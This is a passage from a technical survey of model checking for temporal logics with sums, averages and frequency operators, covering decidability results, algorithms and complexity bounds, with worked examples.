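
Edge counts give the total at the end of a path but not the order in which the path took its edges, so they cannot express the condition that EG or EU places on every step. Counting would also fail if a low total could block an edge. This happens in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent systems, because their counters cannot go below zero. Model checking is undecidable for Petri nets even with the EF logic. According to the survey *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024), it becomes decidable for nets whose reachable configurations have a computable description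 in Presburger arithmetic. Such a description always exists for a quantitative Kripke structure because no total blocks an edge.

Boker and colleagues also allow a fairness condition, which limits the check to runs that visit certain states infinitely often. The algorithm first deletes the states from which no such run exists. It can then ignore the condition, since EF depends only on a finite piece of a run. If the battery-powered sensor must send infinitely often, the algorithm deletes the state "sleep".

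The translation also works in reverse: one can turn every sentence of Presburger arithmetic into a model-checking question. Take the sentence that every number is even or odd. The graph has a state with a loop that adds 1 to x on every visit, and an exit to a state marked "x chosen". After that comes the same arrangement for y. A run can choose any values by going round the loops as often as necessary, or skip a loop to choose 0. The sentence then becomes

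AG (x chosen → EF (y chosen and (Sum(x) = 2 · Sum(y) or Sum(x) = 2 · Sum(y) + 1)))

Here AG corresponds to "for all" and EF to "there is", so checking the EF logic with sums is exactly as hard as deciding Presburger arithmetic, up to a polynomial.

### Comparing a sum with an average

The EF logic allows the same linear comparisons as the extended LTL, so a single inequality cannot mix a sum with an average. The translation into Presburger arithmetic requires this restriction, because Presburger arithmetic cannot express the product of two unknowns. If N is the number of steps so far, Sum(v) ≥ Avg(u) means N · Sum(v) ≥ Sum(u), where N and Sum(v) are both unknown because they depend on the path.

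On any given finite system, however, we can avoid the ban. An average lies between the smallest and the largest value of its variable. Suppose that u is always between 0 and 10 and v is always a whole number. Then Sum(v) ≥ Avg(u) is true if Sum(v) is at least 10 and false if Sum(v) is negative. That leaves ten cases, Sum(v) = 0 to Sum(v) = 9, and in each of them the inequality compares Avg(u) with a constant. Joining the cases with "or" gives an ordinary formula of the logic, but a longer one, whose length grows with the range of u.

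### Average waiting time

Many averages are not averages over steps. The average waiting time of a service is the number of steps spent waiting divided by the number of requests, and the share of correct outputs needs a different denominator if some steps produce no output. For such cases Boker and colleagues introduce controlled accumulation. A controlled average has the form

cAvg(u, r₁, v, r₂) = (sum of u over the steps at which r₁ applies) / (sum of v over the steps at which r₂ applies)

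The variable v must be positive. The conditions r₁ and r₂ are regular expressions over the history so far, so a finite automaton can detect when they apply. The average is undefined until r₂ first applies.

For the waiting time, u and v are both 1. Condition r₁ applies while a request is waiting for its grant, and r₂ applies when a new request arrives and no earlier one is waiting. A client that repeats an unanswered request therefore does not add to the number of requests. The following run has three requests, and the third gets no answer:

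| Step | Event | Steps waited so far | Requests so far | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | grant | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | request | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | grant | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | request | 5 | 3 | 1⅔ |
| 11 | | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | | 10 | 3 | 3⅓ |

If the specification requires an average of at most 3 at every step, the run violates it at step 12. The average includes the time a pending request has already waited, so a system cannot keep its average low by never answering a difficult request.

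To check such a requirement, the algorithm first adds a finite memory to the model, here a single bit that records whether a request is waiting. It then replaces the average with a sum, much as with the 95 per cent limit. Every step of waiting adds 1 to a running balance, and every new request subtracts 3. The average is at most 3 exactly when the balance is at most 0. In the example, the balance is −2 after step 0, 0 after step 2, −4 after step 7 and +1 after step 12. The EF logic therefore remains decidable when it includes comparisons of controlled averages with constants.

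Here too, quick answers allow later requests to wait longer. After 100 requests that each waited one step, the balance is −200, and the next request can wait 203 steps before the average exceeds 3. To protect individual clients, a specification needs a separate limit on each wait, which can be checked with finite memory. *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) introduces a later formalism that can assign a whole run the long-run average of individual totals such as these waits.

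Boker and colleagues prove that model checking becomes undecidable if the logic can compare two controlled averages, for example to require that the average wait of ordinary customers never exceed that of premium customers. Plain averages at the same step share a denominator, which cancels out. Controlled averages may have different denominators, and comparing them can then express multiplication, since for nonzero x, Sum(z) / Sum(x) = Sum(y) means that z = x · y. Because EF and AG can stand in for "there is" and "for all", the logic could then express every sentence about whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and no algorithm can decide which of those are true. Splitting the comparison into finitely many cases does not help, because a controlled average can grow without limit while its denominator stays at 1. A specification can still set a separate fixed limit for each group of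 customers.

### Cost and tools

In 2011, Boker and colleagues estimated that their method takes time roughly quadruply exponential in the size of the model. There can be exponentially many segments, which makes the Presburger sentence exponentially long, and the best known algorithms for Presburger arithmetic take triply exponential time. They left open whether an algorithm could avoid the segments and how much time any algorithm must take.

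Their 2014 version answers both questions. It replaces the segments by a known formula whose length is only linear in the size of the graph. One way to exclude stray loops without listing segments is to number the states that a path visits. Each of them except the first must have an edge leading to it, among those the path uses, from a state with a smaller number. The trader who sells without entering "sell" fails this test, because the only used edge into "sell" comes from "sell" itself. For a graph with n edges and a formula of length l in which EF operators are nested d deep, the new bound on the time is

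2^(2^((n · l)^O(d)))

where O(d) stands for at most a constant times d. This is triply exponential in general but doubly exponential if the nesting depth is fixed.

The reverse translation shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that deciding Presburger arithmetic takes at least doubly exponential time even on a nondeterministic machine, so the same is true of the EF logic with sums. The bounds for Presburger arithmetic have hardly changed since. *On Presburger arithmetic extended with non-unary counting quantifiers* (2022) gives triply exponential time and doubly exponential space as the best known bounds for deterministic algorithms.

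The worst case requires deeply nested formulas, which few engineers would write. Checking a formula with a single EF only requires deciding whether a path with certain totals exists. Haase and Halfon (2014), in *Integer Vector Addition Systems with States*, study this problem for finite graphs with integer counters that may go negative, which are essentially quantitative Kripke structures. The problem is NP-complete, so solvers that handle large practical instances of other NP-complete problems are a natural choice. It remains NP-complete if some steps can reset a counter to zero, as with a monthly budget, because only changes since the last reset matter. It becomes undecidable if steps can multiply counters by constants, even with only two counters.

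A formula of the form AG EF, such as the requirement that both accounts can always recover, becomes a sentence that begins with "for all" and continues with "there is". Haase and Halfon cite an upper bound of coNEXP for such sentences, which means that a nondeterministic machine can recognise the false ones in exponential time. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024) improves one step of the solving process by removing a whole block of "there is" quantifiers while making the formula at most exponentially longer. It also proves that some formulas require exponential growth.

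No tool for the EF logic with sums appears to have been published. *Fast Ramsey Quantifier Elimination in LIRA (with applications to liveness checking)* (Lichtner, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest alternative, a chain of programs. The first, FASTer, takes a system with integer counters and tries to compute a Presburger formula that describes which configurations can reach which others. The other programs use this formula to determine whether the system has certain infinite runs, such as one in which a process waits forever. On eight benchmarks, including protocols for mutual exclusion and for keeping processor caches consistent, the whole chain took between about an eighth of a second and three minutes, although some intermediate formulas had more than 25 million parts.

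In the slowest case, FASTer took 126 of the 173 seconds. It handles a harder problem than the one here, because steps in its systems can depend on the values of the counters, and it does not always succeed. A checker for the EF logic could skip this stage and pass its sentence directly to an existing solver, because the linear-length path formula already describes which totals are reachable.

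## LTL with long-run averages

Adding running sums to LTL makes model checking undecidable because a formula can test the sums at every step of a run. Boker and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable if the numerical assertions concern only the average over the whole infinite run. Such an assertion is true or false of a run as a whole, so it cannot be used to check whether a simulated counter machine took the correct branch at a particular step.

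### Two new assertions

The extended logic has two new atomic formulas, LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c and LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c, where v is a numeric variable and c a constant. The first holds if, for every number below c, the running averages of v eventually stay above that number. The second holds if they exceed each such number infinitely often. Upper bounds need no new syntax, because LimSupAvg(v) ≤ c is equivalent to LimInfAvg(−v) ≥ −c, and a second variable can hold −v.

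A specification can now combine a temporal requirement with a long-run average. For example, the following formula requires that every request eventually gets a grant and that the long-run average cost is at most 5:

G (request → F grant) and LimSupAvg(cost) ≤ 5

LTL and conditions on long-run averages can each express requirements that the other cannot. *On Omega-Languages Defined by Mean-Payoff Conditions* (Alur, Degorre and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a network that may lose messages. The requirement that only finitely many messages get lost is the LTL property F G delivered. No LTL formula can express the requirement that the share of lost messages is negligible, which is written LimInfAvg(delivered) ≥ 1. A network that loses messages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the second requirement but not the first. The paper also proves that conditions on long-run averages cannot express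 "infinitely often", since an event that becomes ever rarer can leave the same averages as one that stops.

The assertions compare a variable's long-run average with a constant, not with another variable's. For running averages, checking whether the average of v − u is at least 0 compares v with u. This check doesn't work for long-run averages because the running averages of v and u may reach their low points at different times. For example, in the earlier sequence with blocks of doubling length, v could be 1 only in the blocks of ones and u could be 1 only in the blocks of zeros, with both 0 elsewhere. Their running averages both have a limit inferior of 1/3, but the running average of v − u has a limit inferior of −1/3.

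### Taking the assertions out of the formula

A finite beginning does not affect a long-run average, so the average has the same value from every point of a run. An assertion about it is therefore true at every step or at none. Boker and colleagues give this example:

(p or LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c) U (q or LimSupAvg(u) ≥ c)

If the assertion about u is true, the right-hand side holds immediately, and so does the whole formula. If the assertion about u is false but the one about v is true, the left-hand side holds at every step and the formula reduces to F q. If both are false, the formula reduces to p U q.

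In the same way, a formula with n assertions splits into 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of the assertions' truth values. Each case consists of a plain LTL formula and conditions on long-run averages, joined by "and".

Temporal operators in front of an assertion can therefore be misleading. The formula G (alarm → LimSupAvg(cost) ≤ 5) means only that no alarm ever occurs or the average cost over the whole run is at most 5. It is easy to misread as requiring low costs after each alarm.

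To check a specification, the algorithm negates it and looks for a run that satisfies one of the resulting cases. Negating the specification about requests and costs gives two cases: either the run's long-run average cost is above 5, or the average is at most 5 but some request is never granted.

### Adding an automaton

For the LTL part of each case, the algorithm builds a Büchi automaton, which is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences and may have a choice of next states. It accepts a sequence if some way of making these choices visits an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, which may be exponentially larger than the formula.

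An automaton for G (request → F grant) can have just two states, "settled" and "pending". A grant takes it to "settled", a request without a grant takes it to "pending", and at any other step it stays where it is. Only "settled" is accepting. If some request never gets a grant, the automaton stays in "pending" forever from that request on.

The algorithm then builds the product of the system and the automaton, a graph whose states are pairs of a system state and an automaton state. Each pair keeps the numbers of its system state. It remains to check whether the product has a run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often and has suitable long-run averages.

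As an example, consider a system that starts in "idle" and receives a request at every idle step:

| State | Harm | Benefit | Facts | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 | request | idle, work, answer |
| work | 1 | 3 | | idle, work |
| answer | 4 | 0 | grant | idle |

Is there a run on which every request gets a grant, the average harm is at most 0.2 and the average benefit is at least 0.5? As a formula, the run has to satisfy

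G (request → F grant) and LimSupAvg(harm) ≤ 0.2 and LimInfAvg(benefit) ≥ 0.5

Here, the product is no larger than the system, because the automaton is in "settled" after reading "answer" and in "pending" after reading "idle" or "work".

### The convex-hull test

Every infinite run eventually stays within one strongly connected component, a maximal set of states in which each state can reach all the others. In the example, all three states belong to a single component.

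Within a component, long-run averages depend only on the simple cycles, which are loops that pass through no state twice. Whenever a path returns to a state, one can cut out the loop it has just completed. Repeating this splits the path into simple cycles and a remainder that repeats no state and so has no more steps than there are states. On a long path the remainder has little effect on the average, which is therefore close to the mean of the cycles' averages, weighted by the time spent in each cycle.

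The example has four simple cycles:

| Cycle | Average harm | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 |
| work | 1 | 3 |
| idle, work | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| idle, answer | 2 | 0 |

The weighted means of a set of points form its convex hull. With harm on one axis and benefit on the other, the hull of these four points is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 0). The algorithm must check whether this triangle contains a point that meets both thresholds.

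Suppose a run spends a share t of its time in the loop at "work" and the rest in the loop at "idle". Its average harm is t and its average benefit is 3t. The thresholds require t ≤ 1/5 and 3t ≥ 1/2, so any share from 1/6 to 1/5 satisfies both. For example, repeating 9 idle steps followed by 2 work steps forever gives an average harm of 2/11, about 0.18, and an average benefit of 6/11, about 0.55. A benefit threshold of 0.7 could not be met, because no point of the triangle has a benefit more than three times its harm, which limits the benefit to 3/5 when harm is at most 1/5.

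Alur and colleagues developed this kind of test for conditions on long-run averages alone, without a temporal formula. They also cover runs whose averages do not converge. The limit points of such a run's averages, which the averages approach again and again, form a closed, bounded and connected set. Every nonempty set of this kind inside the hull is the set of limit points for some run.

LimInfAvg(benefit) ≥ 0.5 and LimSupAvg(harm) ≤ 0.2 are universal conditions, which all of these points must satisfy. LimSupAvg(benefit) ≥ 0.5 and LimInfAvg(harm) ≤ 0.2 are existential conditions, which need only one suitable point each. The algorithm removes from the hull every point that violates a universal condition. It then checks that at least one point remains and that each existential condition holds at some remaining point, not necessarily the same one.

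A specification meant to limit harm should therefore use the limit superior. The conditions LimInfAvg(harm) ≤ 0.1 and LimSupAvg(benefit) ≥ 2 are both existential. A run can satisfy both by alternating between idling and work in ever longer phases, as in the earlier example with two loops, even though no point of the triangle satisfies both.

### Ever rarer visits

The run with 9 idle steps and 2 steps of work has suitable averages but never grants a request. If it also went through "answer" in each round and then took the required idle step, its average harm would rise to 6/13, about 0.46.

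But the LTL part only requires that another grant always comes eventually. Boker and colleagues prove that inserting the same finite detour around steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on leaves the limit inferior and limit superior of the running average unchanged. Only about log₂ n detours begin in the first n steps. If a detour has k steps and every value has absolute value at most c, the detours contribute at most about c · k · log₂ n to the sum, so their contribution to the average tends to 0 as n grows.

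In the example, the detour consists of "answer" and "idle" and causes 4 units of harm. After 1,000 steps of the original run, ten detours have raised the average harm to about 0.217, which is above the limit. After a million steps, only 20 detours have occurred and the average is about 0.1819, very close to 2/11. Every request gets a grant, so the answer to the question is yes.

The algorithm can therefore test the two parts separately. It looks for a reachable component of the product that contains an accepting pair and passes the convex-hull test. The run that passes the test does not have to visit the accepting pair, because rare detours can add those visits.

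The same idea connects cycles that have no state in common. *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression* (Velner, 2011), where formulas can also add long-run averages together, constructs a run that goes through the chosen cycles in rounds and repeats each of them ℓ times as often in round ℓ as in round 1. After j rounds, the number of connecting steps is proportional to j, but the total number of steps grows like j². The number of repetitions has to grow slowly because if it doubled each round, the latest cycle's repetitions would always make up a large part of the run so far, and the averages would keep oscillating.

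Some thresholds can be met only by runs of this kind. If the example requires a benefit of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the only suitable point is (0.2, 0.6). A run that repeats a fixed loop containing an answer misses this point, because an answer adds harm without benefit, but a run with ever rarer answers reaches it exactly. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) gives a similar example in which a run has to divide its time equally between two states and moving between them lowers the averages. When a finite system violates a plain LTL specification, a tool can always print a violating run that ends in a fixed loop. With long-run averages there may be no such run, and the tool would have to report a list of cycles with their shares of time.

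As answers become rarer, waits also become longer. An engineer can prevent such waits with a deadline, which LTL can express with nested "next" operators, but the deadline may make the thresholds impossible to meet. Suppose each request in the example must get its grant within 50 steps. At least 80 per cent of all steps must be idle, because each non-idle step causes at least 1 unit of harm. There can be at most 50 idle steps per answer, so at least 1.6 per cent of all steps are answers. These answers add at least 0.064 to the average harm, which leaves at most 0.136 for work and limits the average benefit to 0.408.

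### Linear programming instead of listing cycles

Because a graph can have exponentially many simple cycles, Boker and colleagues estimated in 2011 that their algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula.

Tomita, Hiura and colleagues, in *A Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Constraints* (2012), avoid listing the cycles by using one unknown for each edge of a component, which represents how often a run takes that edge relative to the others. The unknowns must be nonnegative and satisfy the same flow equations as the edge counts of a path that ends where it began. The thresholds become linear inequalities. In the example, one solution gives the loop at "idle" a share of 9/11, the loop at "work" 2/11 and all other edges 0.

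This solution is valid here because the component contains paths between the two loops, and a run can use those paths less and less often. It would be invalid for the EF logic with sums because it does not itself connect the loops. The shares also do not have to be whole numbers. The algorithm only has to solve linear programming problems, which takes polynomial time, rather than decide a sentence of Presburger arithmetic.

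In 2014, Boker and colleagues used such methods to improve their time bound, making it polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like model checking for plain LTL.

Linear programming can also find the best possible value. In the example, the highest average benefit with an average harm of at most 0.2 is 0.6. This assumes that the system controls every choice. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) studies the harder question of whether some agents have a strategy that guarantees both the temporal goal and the averages, whatever the other agents do.

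Tomita and colleagues also extend the logic itself. In their version, the amount added at a step can depend on whether a temporal formula is true there. Suppose a machine costs 4 per step while it is on, plus 6 for each start and 5 for each shutdown. A limit on its average cost then becomes

LimSupAvg(6 · [not on and X on] + 4 · [on] + 5 · [on and X not on]) < 3

where square brackets turn true into 1 and false into 0. Alternating between ten steps on and ten steps off costs 51 per 20 steps, or 2.55 on average, which is within the limit. Switching at every step costs 7.5 on average. Since such a formula may refer to the future, the algorithm introduces a new fact p for each temporal formula φ in brackets and adds the condition G (p ↔ φ).

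This makes it useful to check whether a specification is satisfiable. In the logic of Boker and colleagues, the numeric variables can take any values, so almost any consistent set of thresholds is satisfiable. In the new logic, the costs can follow entirely from the events, so an engineer can find out whether any pattern of switching meets both the cost limit and the other requirements before a model of the machine exists. Tomita and colleagues give exponential-time algorithms for both satisfiability and model checking.

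### Harm that leaves the average unchanged

A long-run average does not depend on any finite beginning, so a system that causes a billion units of harm on its first day and none afterwards satisfies LimSupAvg(harm) ≤ 0. A system that causes one unit of harm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on also satisfies it, although its total harm grows without limit. Adding the LTL formula F G harmless, where "harmless" marks the states with no harm, excludes the second system but not the first.

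A log of the system's behaviour also cannot show whether the system violates a long-run limit on average harm. However high the average has been so far, later steps can still bring it down to any level that the system can sustain from there. A monitor watching the running system therefore never reaches a step at which it can detect a violation and raise an alarm.

A running average does reflect early harm, but adding it to LTL makes model checking undecidable. A limit that can be checked with finite memory is a safer addition. For example, a specification can require that harm average at most 0.2 per step in the long run and total at most 40 units in any 100 consecutive steps. The second condition limits early harm, and an algorithm can still check both conditions together.

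## Operators for "most of the time" and "on average until"

LTL can include long-run averages and stay decidable because they do not depend on any single step of a run. Many requirements fall between long-run averages and running sums, such as "when the system shuts down, most of its outputs so far have been correct". This requirement involves no amounts, only a coarse condition on a share of steps, such as "at least half". Even a logic limited to such conditions is usually strong enough to simulate a program.

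### At least half of the past

Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn study one of the weakest logics of this kind. It describes finite runs, and its only temporal operator is F, which together with "not" also gives G. There is no "next" and no "until". They add the operator PM ("past majority"):

PM φ holds at step n exactly if φ held on at least n/2 of the steps 0, 1, …, n − 1

They prove that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable.

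In the earlier proof for LTL with running sums, the graph enforced the order of the commands and the formula only checked the zero tests. A satisfiability question has no graph, so here the formula must enforce the order as well as check the zero tests. It has no operator for "at the next step", so the proof builds a substitute from PM.

It starts with an "exactly half" test. Half φ is short for "PM φ and PM not φ", which holds if φ was true on exactly half of the earlier steps. At odd steps it is false for every φ, since an odd number of steps cannot be split into equal halves. The following formula uses this to force a run to alternate between two facts, "white" and "shadow":

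white and G (white ↔ not shadow) and G (white → F shadow) and G (white ↔ Half white)

At step 0 there are no earlier steps, and zero is half of zero, so Half white is true and the step must be white. At step 1, the only earlier step was white, so Half white is false and the step must be a shadow. At step 2, one of the two earlier steps was white, so the step must be white again, and so on. The third part of the formula prevents the run from ending on a white step.

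Next, every shadow has to repeat the facts of the white step just before it. For each fact σ that can occur on white steps, there is a copy σ′ that can occur on shadows. With "next", one could write G (white → (σ ↔ X σ′)). Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn write instead

G (white → Half ((white and σ) or (shadow and not σ′)))

Suppose that before white step n, σ held on s white steps and σ′ on t shadows. There have been n/2 shadows, so the formula inside Half held on s + n/2 − t steps. This equals n/2 if and only if s = t. The first wrong copy would make s and t differ at the next white step. Only the last pair has no later white step, so a separate formula compares its two members. It identifies the last step as the only one where G shadow is true.

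The copies make it possible to compare how often two facts α and β have occurred on white steps. The test is

Half ((white and α) or (shadow and not β′))

For example, four white steps and four shadows come before step 8. If α and β each held on three of the white steps, the formula inside Half held on 3 + (4 − 3) = 4 of the eight steps, and the test succeeds. If α held on three white steps but β on only two, the formula held on 3 + (4 − 2) = 5 steps, and the test fails.

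Because the formula can express equal counts, it can describe a two-counter machine. Each white step stands for one command and records its line, the next line, the change to each counter and whether each counter is zero beforehand. One part of the formula lists the combinations the program permits, such as "line 1 with x at zero goes to line 5". The table shows the program that moves x into y, with x starting at 1, but omits y and the shadows.

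| White step | Line | Next line | Change to x | Earlier +1s and −1s | x is zero | Earlier arrivals at and departures from line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1 | +1 | 0, 0 | yes | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | no | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1, 0 | no | 1, 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1, 1 | yes | 2, 1 |

The fact "x is zero" must hold exactly where the earlier +1s and −1s are equally frequent, which makes the zero tests correct. Comparing counts also ensures that the lines run in the right order. For every line except the start, arrivals and departures must be equal unless the program is at that line now. At step 10, line 1 has had two arrivals but only one departure, so the program must be at line 1. The proof assumes that no command leads back to itself or to the start, which is easy to arrange. Adding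 "F (next line is 5)" gives a formula that is satisfiable exactly if the program halts.

The proof also works without percentages. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn replace PM with an operator that is true of a fact if no other fact has occurred more often so far. On an alternating run, "white" has held on exactly half of the earlier steps at each white step. If no fact has held more often than that, a fact is among the most frequent exactly when it has held half the time. The formula avoids auxiliary facts that hold too often by using the negation of a fact where necessary.

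### Frequency LTL and the gap in its proof

PM is evaluated backward from the present step, while the earlier logic in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2012) is evaluated forward. It relaxes the "until" operator so that a specification can require, for instance, that a system meet at least 95 per cent of its deadlines. The formula φ U≥c ψ holds if ψ is true at some step n, counted from the present one, and φ is true on at least c · n of the n steps before it. When c = 1, this is the ordinary "until".

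Step n need not be the first step at which ψ is true. In a run that begins r, q, p, p, q, q and continues with r forever, q holds at steps 1, 4 and 5, and the shares of p before these steps are 0/1, 2/4 and 2/5. The formula p U≥½ q is true because the share before step 4 is ½. At the start of a run, this formula means the same as F (q and PM p), so the two logics are closely related.

Frequency LTL has no "exactly half" operator either, but two lower bounds can do the same job. Suppose no step carries both b and d, and consider

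(b U≥½ end) and (d U≥½ end)

If both parts refer to the same occurrence of "end", then b and d each fill at least half of the steps before it, so each fills exactly half. With three letters and a bound of one third, a formula can require k a's, then k b's, then k c's, for any k. Even an automaton with a stack cannot recognise the set of these sequences.

Bollig and colleagues used such pairs of bounds to check that a simulated machine updates its counters correctly, with a marker at the end of each update. But the marker occurs many times in a run, and the two parts of the formula may refer to different occurrences. For example, the sequence

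b, b, d, end, d, d, d, end

satisfies both parts. Before the first marker, two of three steps are b. Before the second, four of seven steps are d. Yet the first block contains two b's and only one d, so a later block can hide an error in an earlier one.

Satisfiability is undecidable for Frequency LTL, but Bollig, Decker and Leucker's original proof of this had a flaw, which Paul Gastin pointed out to them. Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel described the flaw in print in *Averaging in LTL* (2014) and sketched a repair. In 2020, Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn noted that the proof still had no full correction and presented their own theorem as a valid and stronger replacement. Later that year, Bollig, Decker and Leucker supplied a corrected proof in their *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*.

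In the corrected proof, every comparison ends at a marker that is unique in the run, such as the final command or the last separator of a given kind. The comparison that starts at the last block covers only that block, so that block must be balanced. The comparison that starts one block earlier covers both blocks, and since their total and the last block are balanced, the earlier block must be too. Repeating this argument backwards covers the whole run. In the example above, the steps up to the final marker contain two b's and four d's, so a comparison over all of them would reject the sequence.

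The encoding writes each counter value as a row of symbols, white before a command and grey after it. To change the counters from (2, 0) to (2, 1), the run contains two white squares, the command, two grey squares and one grey circle. The command "add 1 to the second counter" counts as a white circle, so the numbers of white and grey circles are equal if and only if the addition is correct. A second set of comparisons checks that the run repeats the grey symbols in white before the next command.

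The 2012 paper also considers a stricter "until", which counts only up to the first step where ψ is true. Both parts of the formula must then refer to the same marker, and Gastin's objection does not arise.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Bouyer and colleagues took a different approach. In their average-LTL, a formula is not simply true or false but has a value between 0 and 1, which measures how well a run meets it. An ordinary fact has the value 0 or 1, and other quantities can lie in between, such as the share of a factory's machines now in use. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. G takes the infimum of a formula's values over all steps, and F the supremum. There are two new operators, written here as avgU and avgG:

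- φ avgU ψ: for each step n, take the average of φ over the n steps before it and the value of ψ at step n, and keep the smaller of the two. The formula's value is the supremum over all n. (For n = 0, only the value of ψ counts.)
- avgG φ: the limit inferior of the running averages of φ.

For a factory schedule, "load avgU stop" is the average share of machines in use until all jobs finish. The value of a system is the supremum over its runs, so it measures the best the system can do.

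Bouyer and colleagues give a small example in which no run achieves this best value. The formula is c avgU b. Every run starts with a, then b, and then either stays in c forever or leaves after k steps and alternates between b and c from then on. The first b after the stay in c comes at step k + 2, and k of the k + 2 steps before it are c, so the average there is k/(k + 2). When k is at least 3, this is the run's highest average at any b.

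| Steps in c | Value of the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, approached but not reached at any step |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 |
| 8 | 4/5 |
| 98 | 49/50 |
| forever | 0 |

The runs' values come arbitrarily close to 1, so the system's value is 1. No run reaches 1, because the first two steps are never c. Even a run that stays in c forever falls short, because its only b comes at step 1, with no c before it.

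"Does the system have a value of at least ½?" and "Is there a run with a value of at least ½?" are therefore different questions. Bouyer and colleagues prove that both are undecidable, and that they remain so if "at least" is replaced with "more than", "less than", "at most" or "exactly". The proofs adapt to any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

For single runs, the proof resembles the one for Frequency LTL. A formula compares complementary counts in each step of a simulated machine and takes the smallest of the resulting shares. Two complementary shares add to 1, so the smaller one is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if the machine's step is correct. The run ends in a unique marker, so later steps cannot hide an error. A run has the value ½ if and only if it simulates a correct computation that halts.

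This argument fails for the value of the system, because an error can lower a run's value by very little. If a counter is at one million and the run gets it wrong by 1, the value drops below ½ by less than a millionth. Some machines run forever but would halt after a single such error, and the error can occur at any counter value, however large. The system for such a machine therefore has the value ½, just as if the machine halted.

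Bouyer and colleagues get around this with a self-referential argument. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a system has the value ½. One could then write a program C that takes any program B as input, builds the system that simulates B running on its own code, and applies the algorithm. C rejects B if the value is ½ and accepts B otherwise. Now run C on its own code:

- If C accepts, the value is not ½. But an accepting computation gives the system the value ½, a contradiction.
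- If C rejects, the value is ½ although no correct computation accepts. Bouyer and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the program runs forever, because the errors must occur at ever larger counter values. But C has stopped, again a contradiction.

They also prove that approximation is undecidable, in the sense that no algorithm can always determine whether the value lies strictly between c − ε and c + ε. Since no value exceeds 1, choosing c = 1 and ε = ½ turns this into the question of whether the value is more than ½, which is already undecidable. This argument does not exclude an algorithm that returns some number within ε of the true value, because such a number would not settle whether a value near an endpoint lies inside the interval.

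### Long-run averages of formulas

The operator avgG resembles the assertion LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c, which leaves LTL decidable. But v has a fixed value in each state, whereas avgG can be applied to temporal formulas, whose values depend on the future. Consider the formula "(not answer) U work", meaning that work comes before the next answer, on a run that repeats

idle, idle, work, idle, answer

It is true at the first three steps and false at the last two, so its long-run average is 3/5. It is true at two of the three visits to the state "idle", and the state alone does not distinguish the third visit from the others.

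For true/false formulas, this alone is a solvable problem, because a new fact can stand for the formula, as in the logic of Tomita and colleagues. The fact's value at each idle step is then a guess about whether work will come first, and an automaton rejects the run if a guess turns out to be wrong.

Nesting causes a further change. The assertion LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c is either true or false of a run, so the algorithm can treat the two cases separately. By contrast, avgG q is a number, and other operators can compute with it. Take

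avgG (p and avgG q)

and suppose that q has the long-run average A. At a step where p is true, "p and avgG q" has the value A, the smaller of 1 and A. Where p is false, it has the value 0. The whole formula is therefore the product of the long-run averages of p and q. If each fact holds half the time, the value is 1/4, even if they never hold together. The linear programs that check LTL with long-run averages cannot express such a product, because they only handle sums of unknowns with fixed coefficients.

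An avgU inside another operator is harder still, because it can take infinitely many values, like the fractions k/(k + 2) above, and no finite set of new facts can record them. The undecidability proofs of Bouyer and colleagues use avgU but not avgG, so they do not cover formulas whose only averaging operator is avgG.

### Percentages without nesting or negation

The undecidability proofs apply a comparison at every step of a run. If a formula can require only a fixed number of comparisons, an algorithm can again decide whether it is satisfiable. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn define such a logic, LTL%. It contains all of LTL on finite runs, plus formulas like

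F (shutdown and P<20% alarm)

which means that at some shutdown, fewer than 20 per cent of the earlier steps had an alarm. The two formulas inside F can be any LTL formulas. "And" and "or" can join these percentage formulas to others, but "not" cannot apply to them, and none can stand inside another.

Each percentage formula needs only one witness, a step at which its condition holds. The algorithm marks the witness, the b steps before it, and the s of those earlier steps that have an alarm. The condition becomes the inequality 100 · s < 20 · b. A finite automaton checks the LTL part and the marks, and the inequalities constrain how often each mark occurs in the whole run. This combination is called a Parikh automaton, and an algorithm can check whether it accepts any run. The method takes nondeterministic exponential time. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn conjecture that polynomial memory is enough.

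The ban on negation is less restrictive than it looks, because a model checker searches for violations. A run violates "at every step, at least 95 per cent of earlier outputs are correct" if it satisfies F (P<95% correct), which belongs to LTL%. As with running sums, it is harder to check that the share eventually reaches 95 per cent, and LTL% cannot express a violation of that requirement.

Removing F and G instead also restores decidability, but the remaining formulas can describe only the start of a run. With only "next" and the percentage operators, a formula with d nested "next" operators depends on just the first d + 1 steps. The problem is then NP-complete.

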